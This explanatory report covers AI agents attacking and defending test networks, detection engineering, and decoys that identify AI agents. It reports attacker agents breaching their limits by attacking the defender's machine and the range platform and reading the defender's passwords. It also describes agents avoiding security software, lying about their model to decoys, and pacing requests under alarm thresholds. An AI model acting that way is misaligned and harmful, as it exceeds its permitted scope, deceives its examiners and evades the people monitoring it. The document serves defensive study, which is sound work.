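The researchers then added a defender that ran the same model, knew the whole network and had a 30-minute head start. This time the attacker needed twelve hours and took six machines. The defender had changed all the passwords in the company's Windows domain, but not the factory password on the monitoring system. That system had logged the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker logged in to it, found an administrator's new password and used it to take over the domain. A plan written beforehand could not have included this step, because the log entry did not exist until the defender changed the password.

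The other range, which the researchers call military-grade, imitates a hospital and a government agency. An unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to conquer it, but captured nothing when a defender was present.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that defender agents cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but some of their results are worse. When a smaller model called alias2-mini defended the enterprise range, the attacker took 11 machines again, and the defender locked itself out during the exercise. On MHBench, an open-source set of test networks, a defender that guarded one machine out of 30 got credit for stopping 33% of the flags because the score counted ten flags that the attacker had never reached. The attacker captured the other 20, as many as with no defender.

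### Five groups and one model

In June 2026, several of the same researchers gave the attacker the identities of five state-linked groups, known as advanced persistent threats or APTs (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026, *Synthetic APTs*). APT28 and APT44 (better known as Sandworm) belong to Russian military intelligence, APT29 belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, APT41 is Chinese and Lazarus is North Korean. The researchers wrote a profile of each group's aims, habits and signature techniques, with example commands. On a given range, everything else about the attacker stayed the same, including its model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its orders.

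The attacker used each of the five profiles on both ranges from the April study, once against Opus 4.6 as the defender and once against alias2-mini, for a total of 20 runs. The defender again started 30 minutes early, and the two agents then worked against each other for about five and a half hours. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled. The last column shows the share of techniques observed on the enterprise range that appear in the real group's ATT&CK profile, which the researchers call precision.

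| Profile | Enterprise range, Opus defends | Enterprise range, alias2-mini defends | Military range, Opus defends | Military range, alias2-mini defends | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

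Balassone and colleagues class all ten enterprise runs as compromises and all ten military runs as defended or stalemates. The agent with the Lazarus profile took over the whole enterprise domain in 84 minutes, and the Opus defender never detected it. The APT28 agent found the main logon server locked down and reached it by tunnelling through another machine. It also found a readable password that the defender's security script had left in a Windows folder. The APT44 agent got no further than two firewalls, because the defender had changed all 18 domain passwords before the agent arrived.

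The perfect split depends on how the researchers classed two of the runs. The APT44 agent took two machines on each range, which they counted as a compromise on the enterprise range and a defence on the military one. Their rule defines a compromise as control of the domain or at least three machines, and a defence as the loss of at most one machine, so two machines fit neither. On the military range, the agent took both machines after the defender's session had ended. Even if both runs count as draws, the split is too strong to be plausibly due to chance.

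The cause is less clear. Balassone and colleagues name network layout as the main factor, since the military range has strict internal boundaries and the enterprise range has few. But the enterprise range also had factory passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools. When alias2-mini held the military range in April, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly credited the strong passwords and limits on repeated logins already in place. Two ranges aren't enough to separate these explanations, but testing a range with strict boundaries and factory passwords would help.

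The time limit also helped the defenders. In April, an unopposed attacker took only three machines on the military range in about four hours, so an attacker facing defenders was unlikely to take the whole range in five and a half. The result also comes from a model from February, and a newer one such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke through AISI's well-protected Zero Energy range, might do better.

On the enterprise range, the choice of defender mattered more than the wins and losses show. Opus lost 4.6 machines on average, while the smaller alias2-mini lost 9.8 and did worse against all five profiles. That would happen only one time in 32 if the two models were equally good.

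Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the attack framework and alias2-mini, although the paper declares no competing interests. They report their own model's failures in detail, but a company that sells AI security agents has a reason to find that such agents are formidable. No other team has yet repeated the full experiment.

### The defenders' own tool

In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attackers took over Velociraptor, a program defenders use to inspect and run commands on machines across a network. The attackers logged in with the default password and could then run commands with full rights on every machine it managed. Balassone and colleagues report that no profile included an instruction to do this. They call the behaviour undocumented and consider it their most consistent finding.

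Compared with the profiles, the takeover used a new attack path, through the defenders' own console, and probably a new procedure. The vulnerability was a factory password, which is among the oldest kinds of weakness. The technique was not new either, as the researchers' tables file the takeover under two existing ATT&CK entries, software deployment tools (T1072) and remote access tools (T1219). The tables also list the first among the techniques that the real APT44 uses.

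Each attack used the same model on the same range with the same password, so the eight takeovers don't count as eight separate inventions. In April, an attacker without a group profile had already hijacked Velociraptor on that range, so the profiles neither caused nor prevented the behaviour.

The takeover is still the best argument for this kind of test. An emulation plan built from Lazarus's ATT&CK page would probably never have included the monitoring console. The company could have passed with high coverage even though anyone who knew a default password could run commands on most of its machines, through a channel the security team trusts. Changing the password takes a minute, but someone first has to know that it matters.

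### What happens to attribution

Analysts try to work out who is behind an intrusion partly by comparing its tactics, techniques and procedures with those of known groups, and governments use the answers to justify sanctions and indictments. Balassone and colleagues conclude that AI agents undermine this in two ways. Agents assigned to imitate different groups began in much the same way, by scanning, listing services and guessing passwords, because they shared a model and a set of tools. Later, 55 to 80% of their techniques matched those of the assigned group, so someone could use such an agent to pass as a foreign state.

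These two arguments are in tension. The researchers write that the agents could plausibly be mistaken for the real groups, but also that the attacks bear little resemblance to the assigned profiles, since no run used more than 34% of the techniques in its profile that were possible on the ranges.

The precision figures are weak evidence of impersonation. Balassone and colleagues wrote the profiles from the same ATT&CK pages they used for scoring, so a high score partly shows that the model follows instructions. The same model drafted the reports that assigned techniques to its actions, though a person checked them against the logs.

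A more serious gap is that nobody measured how well each attack matched the groups it was not imitating. The paper's tables allow a rough check. They highlight nine of the 29 techniques from the Lazarus agent's run against Opus. Six of the nine appear in the researchers' list for APT28, and only three in their list for Lazarus. This is a small, hand-picked sample, and if a technique also matches its own sub-techniques, the counts become seven for APT28 and five for Lazarus. But the check suggests that much of the score comes from techniques that many groups use, such as running PowerShell and copying passwords out of Windows.

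Balassone and colleagues also report no trial in which analysts read the logs and named a group. Besides techniques, analysts would consider the servers an attacker used, the malware's code, the choice of victims and stray clues such as the Russian comments in exploit_agent. The agents sent no targeted phishing emails on the enterprise range, and they didn't use custom malware or cover their tracks on either range. The real groups are known for all three. Attackers have also impersonated others without AI. The APT44 profile mentions Olympic Destroyer, a 2018 attack in which Sandworm planted North Korean and Chinese code to mislead investigators.

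The "collapse" of attribution in the paper's full title therefore seems too strong. But the experiment does give analysts a reason to put less weight on a list of techniques that fits a known group. All 20 runs used one attacker model in one framework, so attacks by different models may well look less alike. The paper's preliminary check in a second framework covered only APT28 and APT29.

### What counts as a successful defence

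The result of an adaptive test can depend on how winning is defined. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, staged 23 matches on a commercial platform where two teams receive identical vulnerable servers. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Of the 46 teams, 13 (28.3%) broke into the other side's server and 25 (54.3%) patched at least one flaw in their own. On these counts the defenders seem clearly better, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

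But only 11 teams (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept their services fully available, and only 7 (15.2%) did both and also kept the attackers out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, so the 23 matches show either a large advantage for defenders or none, depending on what counts as a successful defence. They don't show that the two sides are equal, because with so few matches the true gap between breaking in and patching without downtime could be anything from about 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

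The April study didn't penalise defenders for downtime. On MHBench's 30-machine network, the most successful defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The attacker captured no flags, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted this as a 100% defence.

Passing a test should require more than quick detection. In the June experiment, alias2-mini detected the APT28 agent after eight minutes, the fastest detection of all, but the attacker then took over 12 machines, including the defender's own. Detection was probably also too easy, because the attacker in April was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and a person using the same model might be quieter.

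The shop's owners would do better to set several conditions before the test. For example, they might require that customer records stay on the file server, that customers can still buy things, and that someone acts on an alert within 20 minutes.

### What a defender gives up

A fixed attack plan works as a regression test because the attack stays the same. An adaptive attacker may succeed in one test and fail in the next only because the agent made worse choices the second time. If it succeeds half the time whatever the defenders change, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that it will succeed in a single test before a change and fail in a single test after it, which will look like an improvement.

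To show reliably that a change has cut the attacker's success rate from 50% to 30%, the owners would need about 93 runs before the change and 93 after it. (This uses the conventional 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.) At six hours a run, that is

$$2 \times 93 \times 6 = 1{,}116$$

hours, or more than six weeks on a single range. The June experiment ran each combination of profile, range and defender once.

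The defence may also change during testing. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) repeatedly tested Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used security product, on an eight-machine lab. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated tool sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In early trials, alerts left over from one run made the product rate the machines as high-risk in the next. Its built-in AI then disabled accounts and isolated machines so quickly that several runs produced almost no data. To reset the lab, the researchers had to restore the machines, clear alerts and risk scores in Microsoft's cloud, and release blocked users by hand. Even with these resets, they found that the product's automatic behaviour varied during the evaluation.

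An agent that chooses its own steps may choose forbidden ones. In the April study, attackers that were blocked went on to attack the defender's machine and the platform that hosted the range. One read the defender's instructions, which were on a computer that both agents used and contained administrator passwords for every machine. In June, one attack crashed the range's console, and another run made more than 80,000 password guesses, which could lock out staff on a live network. The researchers responded with written limits and separate machines. After the incidents at AISI and Hugging Face in July, few organisations would want to rely on written limits alone, so it is sensible to run such tests on an isolated copy of the network. But a copy will lack some of the real network's faults, such as forgotten old servers.

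The models cost little to run. The 23 contest matches used about $194 of model time, or $8 each, and the MHBench defenders cost between $1.31 and $63 a session. People are probably the larger expense, because they have to build the range, restart stuck agents and read the logs. In the contest, they also had to redirect agents that were working on the wrong thing.

### Getting some of it back

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it requires a reliable practice network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a commercial practice network, and eight of the runs ended early because of lost connections or software failures. The platform for the 2025 contest closed that June, so nobody can repeat those matches.

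A fixed seed makes a program draw the same random numbers each time, and this works best in a simulation. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) describes an attacker in CAGE 4, a simulated company network with a trained AI defender. A language model sets the attacker's strategy every 20 steps, and a smaller trained program chooses each action. Testers can run a simulation like this thousands of times at little cost, but the results don't show whether a particular product would detect a particular PowerShell script. On a real cyber range, a seed controls much less, because commercial models don't always give the same answer to the same request, and a server that replies a second late can change what the agent does next.

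Another option is to combine scripted and free tests. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) let agents attack a Windows network in three ways: freely, with a plan the agent wrote itself, and with a plan experts wrote. They divided the attacks into nine or ten tasks, each with a check, such as whether the agent had read a protected file. Agents with expert plans completed more tasks, but failures were common in all three modes, often because of faulty commands or mishandled passwords.

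The checks are the most useful part for a defender because they show how far an attack got. But Mamun and colleagues were measuring the attackers, and one of their plans begins by switching off the antivirus software. A defender using the method would want to leave the antivirus on and see whether the agent could get past it.

Testers could also turn free attacks into scripted ones. They would let the agent attack several times, save the commands from each success, fix the weakness and replay the commands to check that the fix works. Then they would restore the network and let the agent attack freely again. *COHORT* (2026) uses this kind of replay to harden emulated networks, and points out that ordinary emulation platforms carry out attacks but don't propose or check fixes.

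On the enterprise range, the saved script would log in to Velociraptor with the default password. Once the defenders changed that password, the script would fail every time. They would have to let the AI attacker run freely again to see whether it would find the new password in a log.

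## Detecting attacks that keep changing

An AI agent can write a new script for every victim, reword its emails, restructure its malware and reorder the steps of an intrusion, all with very little effort. But to steal the web shop's customer records, it still has to reach the file server, use an account that can read them and send them out over the network. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let AI agents choose their own routes through a cyber range, every successful move to another machine relied on credentials.

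Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that a conventional worm takes the same steps on every machine, so one signature can stop it everywhere. A single signature doesn't work against an agent that chooses each step for itself. Detection rules based on what an attacker has to do should stay useful longer than rules based on how one attack looked, but they usually cause more false alarms.

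### Three rules for one technique

Suppose the attacker uses a scheduled task on the shop's server to keep a malicious program running. A detection rule could look for the program's hash, the command-line tool schtasks.exe, or the record that Windows makes when someone creates a task. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions*, that record is harder for an attacker to avoid than the tool.

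The table gives invented figures for a company with 10 malicious tasks and 2,000 harmless ones in a month.

| Rule | Malicious tasks caught | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of alerts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known file | 1 of 10 | 0 | 100% |
| schtasks.exe | 4 of 10 | 100 | 4% |
| Any new task | 10 of 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| Any new task, with exclusions | 10 of 10 | 40 | 20% |

If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, reviewing the alerts from the "any new task" rule takes 335 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs. The exclusions cut this to about eight hours.

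*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains how to write a rule like the one in the last row. The first step is to find a "spanning set", the records that appear however the attacker performs the technique. For scheduled tasks, this might combine the creation record with changes to the part of the Registry where Windows keeps its tasks. The next step is to choose the records most specific to malicious activity, and exclude harmless cases by details that an attacker can't easily change. For example, it is safer to exclude a well-known updater by its digital signature than by its task name, because attackers can name their own tasks but the signature is much harder to copy.

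The security researcher David Bianco published the "pyramid of pain" in 2013, according to Packt's *The Pyramid of Pain*. It ranks the things defenders can detect by how hard they are for an attacker to replace. From bottom to top, the layers are file hashes, internet addresses, domain names, traces on networks and machines, tools, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Sqrrl, where Bianco then worked, adds in *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* that the higher layers are also harder for defenders to identify and use.

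AI has probably made it easier for attackers to replace their tools. A replacement that took a programmer days may now take a model minutes. AI makes less difference to techniques, the top layer, because Windows records a new scheduled task whether a person or a model wrote the code that created it. An attacker can still switch to another technique, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Components of a Robust Detection* notes, so a company needs good detection rules for several techniques.

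Even a rule that catches every case may not show whether the behaviour is malicious. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Detection Engineering* page calls such behaviour, like the Remote Desktop logon at the web shop, an "ambiguous technique". The current version of the Center's scoring scheme therefore also takes into account context and techniques that tend to occur together. A logon from the web server to the file server is much more suspicious a few minutes after something has read passwords from lsass.exe.

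### Detectors against AI-written malware

Two 2025 studies, *LLMalMorph* and *MalGEN*, tested AI-made malware on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. In *LLMalMorph*, a model modified existing malware. About 72% of the engines detected the original Babuk ransomware, and about 65% detected one of the modified versions. For Conti, another ransomware program, detection fell from 79% to an average of about 72%. For Prosto Stealer, it hardly changed. With 75 engines, a seven-point drop means about five more miss the file.

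*MalGEN* (2025) used models to generate new malware samples, and the engines did far worse. Average detection rates were between 3.8% and 7.1%, and only three to five of more than 75 engines flagged a typical sample. This suggests that much of the protection in the first study came from the engines' familiarity with the original malware. It is less clear how much AI contributed to the low rates in *MalGEN*, because antivirus engines also tend to miss new malware written by people.

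These rates measure agreement among many engines, while a typical victim has only one or two. VirusTotal also mainly examines files, so the results don't show how well a product would detect the same malware from its behavior on a machine.

Some detectors analyze the structure of a program, such as which functions call which others. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (2026) found that an AI model can easily change this structure too. A standard detector scored 57.7% on Android malware unlike its training data. It scored 48.0% on AI-rewritten versions of malware from its training set and 34.0% on rewritten versions of malware it had never seen, with only 100 samples in each of these two tests. Training the detector on deliberately altered programs helped, but the researchers don't claim that the improvement would hold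 against every model that could rewrite malware.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) measured how often detectors found AI agents on a company's own computers and how often they raised false alarms. Two rules based only on behaviour each flagged 4 of 9 harmless workloads, and their published scores imply that they caught 9 and 10 of the 12 agents. On an ordinary workstation, one of the rules also flagged a popular code editor and part of Windows, because both start command shells while keeping encrypted connections open.

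A third detector also checked which online service each program was contacting. It found all 12 agents and raised no false alarms on nine harmless workloads. Nine is too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a detector that wrongly flags 28% of harmless workloads would still make no errors on nine of them about one time in twenty. The third detector also misses agents that reach their model through a service it can't identify. The agents in this test ran on the company's machines, so the results are relevant to malware like LAMEHUG but not to frameworks like ARTEX, which normally run on the attacker's side.

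### Signs of an agent at work

When the attacking agent runs outside the defenders' systems, they see only its effects. CISA advises them to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the machine. Attack frameworks may contact outside services while they test a vulnerability or remove data. CISA also recommends sending logs to a separate, protected system, so that an intruder who controls a machine can't erase the record of how they got in.

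*Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) suggests that defenders look at how an agent fails. In tests with small language models, the agent's commands differed from run to run, which makes them hard to match with a fixed signature. But the agent also got stuck in loops, repeated similar commands and kept trying things the system had blocked, all of which was easy to see in the records. The researchers didn't test any security product, so the study doesn't show whether a defender would catch these traces among the other activity on a busy network.

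All of these signs have innocent causes, and attackers may learn to avoid them.

| Sign | Innocent cause | Why it may fade |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of varied requests | A vulnerability scan that the company ordered | Operators slow their agents down |
| Loops and repeated failures | A broken script or an expired password | Better models make fewer mistakes |
| Security software switched off | Maintenance | Agents avoid protected machines |
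| Unusual outgoing connection | New software | The model runs locally, or the traffic resembles normal use |

Some agents already avoid protected machines. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises a CrowdStrike report on VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The group's agents changed paths when blocked and deliberately avoided machines with endpoint detection software. This is better evidence that ARTEX adapts than the list of attempts in the FBI's warning. Because the agents avoid security software, an alert that it has been disabled might never appear. Defenders may do best to find the machines without endpoint detection software before an agent does.

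An attack that runs its model on the victim's own machine would not need the unusual connection to a model provider. But *Tiny Enough to Break In* notes that running the model there would use a conspicuous amount of computing power. Stolen data would also still have to leave the network.

### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Inside a company network, even a single logon to one deserves attention, so decoys can produce very few false alarms. On the public internet, they attract automated scans all day, and it is hard to tell AI agents from ordinary bots.

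*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) tried to identify language model agents among the attackers of a decoy system, partly by timing their responses. Agents that used GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. But most of the bots that attacked the decoy also answered in under 1.7 seconds, so timing could separate machines from people but not language models from simple scripts. To tell those two apart, the researchers also hid instructions in the decoy's replies that only a language model would be likely to follow.

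Newer models often recognise hidden instructions as a trap. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, therefore built decoys that require an agent to reveal information before it can proceed. One decoy offers the keys for deploying software to a set of electricity substations. To get them, the agent has to name the model it runs on and write several short work records, as a company might require before a change to its systems. If the agent gives no believable name, the researchers compare its writing with samples from known models.

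Researchers tested 15 models on tasks that ranged from finding vulnerabilities to getting in quietly. On the two decoys that used both methods, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, compared with 7% for random guessing. Most of this accuracy came from agents giving their real names, though many first tried false ones. Writing style alone identified the model about half the time.

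When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, 92% of the runs did so, and identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the model in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it relies on any believable name. Defenders who expect attackers to lie would do better to give writing style more weight.

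Another decoy tries to identify the agent's scaffolding, which the researchers call the harness. For example, it leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the agent's software stops waiting. Such behavior depends on the harness's settings, not on which model the agent uses. The decoy correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

The four agents tested were general-purpose and didn't include ARTEX or the other frameworks that CISA names. They also had orders to attack the decoy, whereas a real intruder could leave it alone. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI agent identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when it was told what to look for, and 19% of the time when it wasn't. Once a decoy's design is public, attackers can describe it in their agents' instructions. Pasquini and colleagues expect this, and use AI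 to design and test new decoys.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to fund research on such decoys, and they want existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on AI agents. Both steps would help because defenders have very few records of agents that nobody has caught by other means.

### When attackers slow down

Google has observed that today's frameworks trade stealth for speed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect some agents to stay below alarm thresholds, and a simple example shows how little an attacker might lose by doing so.

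Suppose an agent needs 3,000 requests to find a way into the web shop, and the shop has a rule that raises an alert at more than 60 requests a minute. At 600 requests a minute, the agent finishes in five minutes but sets off the alert. At one request a minute, it avoids the alert but takes 50 hours. If the attacker wants only this shop, the rule gives the defenders about two days, in which they might install an update or notice another sign of the attack.

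An attacker with 200 targets can avoid sending any of them a burst of traffic by sending each one request a minute. The attacker loses little time, because the 200 searches run in parallel and all finish in 50 hours. By comparison, VAPOR PANDA spent 11 days on about 200 organisations. An individual organisation would not detect the pattern, but a shared service that handles traffic to many of the targets might if the requests come from the same addresses.

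Rules that detect bursts of activity are still worth having while so many attackers are careless, and they take little effort. But they shouldn't be the only way to catch an agent. A rule that flags the web server logging on to the file server works whether the intrusion takes an hour or a month, because the attacker still needs that logon or something like it.

### Time to detect and time to contain

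An alert helps only if someone acts on it before the attacker has finished. Cisco Talos warns that the frameworks can work too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and react. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own guidance in October for what it calls "machine-speed intrusions". The condition for a successful defence is

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{contain}} < T_{\text{goal}}$$

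where all three are times: from the attacker's first action to the alert, from the alert to the point where the attacker can go no further, and from the first action to the attacker's goal.

Coverage leaves all of this out. Suppose company A detects 90% of an attacker's steps but takes eight hours to respond, and company B detects only 50% but isolates the affected machine within 15 minutes. An agent attacks both in six steps of ten minutes each. Company A will almost certainly get an alert and will always be too late. Company B is in time if it detects any of the first four steps, which has a probability of

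$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$$

if the detections are independent and isolating the machine ends the attack. Against a patient attacker who takes a day over each step, company A would do slightly better, at over 99.9% against 97%. High coverage is valuable, but only to a company that can respond in time.

Quick detection isn't enough either. On the enterprise range in April, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 but lost more machines.

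Average detection times can also mislead, because they usually include only the attacks that someone detected. Suppose a team detects five of ten test attacks after two minutes each and misses the rest. Its average is two minutes. If a new rule then catches the other five after an hour, the average rises to 31 minutes, although the defence has improved. A better measure would be how many of the ten attacks the team contained before the attacker reached the goal.

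According to FIR Risk's *The Responder's Report*, Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, up from 11. Long espionage operations and North Korean IT workers who got themselves hired account for much of the rise. This median is of little use for judging whether a company could stop an attack that takes an hour.

Attacks were also getting faster for reasons unrelated to AI. Some criminals break into networks and pass the access to other groups. Binary Defense's *Attackers Went Agentic First*, also using Mandiant's data, reports that the median time before this handover fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because of ordinary automation, with the first group now installing the second group's malware in advance.

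### Why defenders can't simply copy the attackers

If people are too slow to contain an attack, a company could let an AI agent do it. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, from September 2026, argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. It starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender who wants to disconnect a server may need the agreement of the people who depend on it.

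Mistakes also do much more harm to defenders than to attackers. If ARTEX crashes a victim's web server, its operator can move to the next target, but if the shop's own agent disconnects that server by mistake, the shop stops selling. The last rule in the table of scheduled tasks produced 50 alerts a month, 40 of them false. An agent that isolated a machine after every alert would disconnect up to 40 machines a month by mistake. That might be acceptable for office laptops, but hardly for the server that takes orders.

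CISA's advice partly addresses this problem. Organisations should decide in advance who may take which containment actions, and test those actions before they need them. The shop's owners could agree that software may isolate any laptop at once, but that isolating the web server requires a call to a named person who is always on duty. They would then settle any disagreement before an attack, when an hour's delay does no harm.

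Agents can also take on work where mistakes do less damage. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend AI for sorting and interpreting alerts. A wrong decision there can hide a real attack, but it doesn't take the shop offline. The NCSC is also open to defensive agents, and its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a British programme to build them for detection, analysis and response.

### Barriers that work without an alarm

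Some defences don't require anyone to recognise the attack. Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only certain connections between them. Least privilege gives each account and program only the access it needs. CISA recommends both, along with logons that need more than a password and that a phishing site can't capture.

If the web shop's software had run without administrator rights, the attacker would have had more trouble reading the administrator's password from memory. If the network had blocked Remote Desktop between the two servers, the attacker could not have used the stolen password over that route. Neither barrier depends on what the attacker's script looks like or whether an AI wrote it.

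Segmentation can remove many paths at once. In a network of 100 machines that can all connect to each other, there are 9,900 possible connections, counting each direction separately. If the company divides the machines into ten groups of ten and allows only 20 connections between groups, 920 remain, or about 9%. An agent that quickly tries everything gains nothing from trying the other 91%, and each attempt gives defenders a precise alert because the company has already prohibited those connections.

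These barriers also slow attackers down, giving defenders more time to respond. AI tests provide encouraging but limited evidence for them. The range with strict internal boundaries withstood all ten June runs, perhaps partly because of its stronger passwords, but OpenAI's strongest models got through Zero Energy. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures, so basic measures still had many weaknesses to fix, at least against the attacks of 2025.

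Barriers also need upkeep, because companies add exceptions when a new program won't work and seldom remove them. Defenders' own tools, such as the Velociraptor console that AI attackers took over in the range tests, often have access to every machine. Some access has to stay open. The shop's website must look up customers' orders, so an attacker who controls the website can look them up too. The owners can still limit the website to one customer's record at a time and cap lookups per hour, so that copying the whole database would take weeks.
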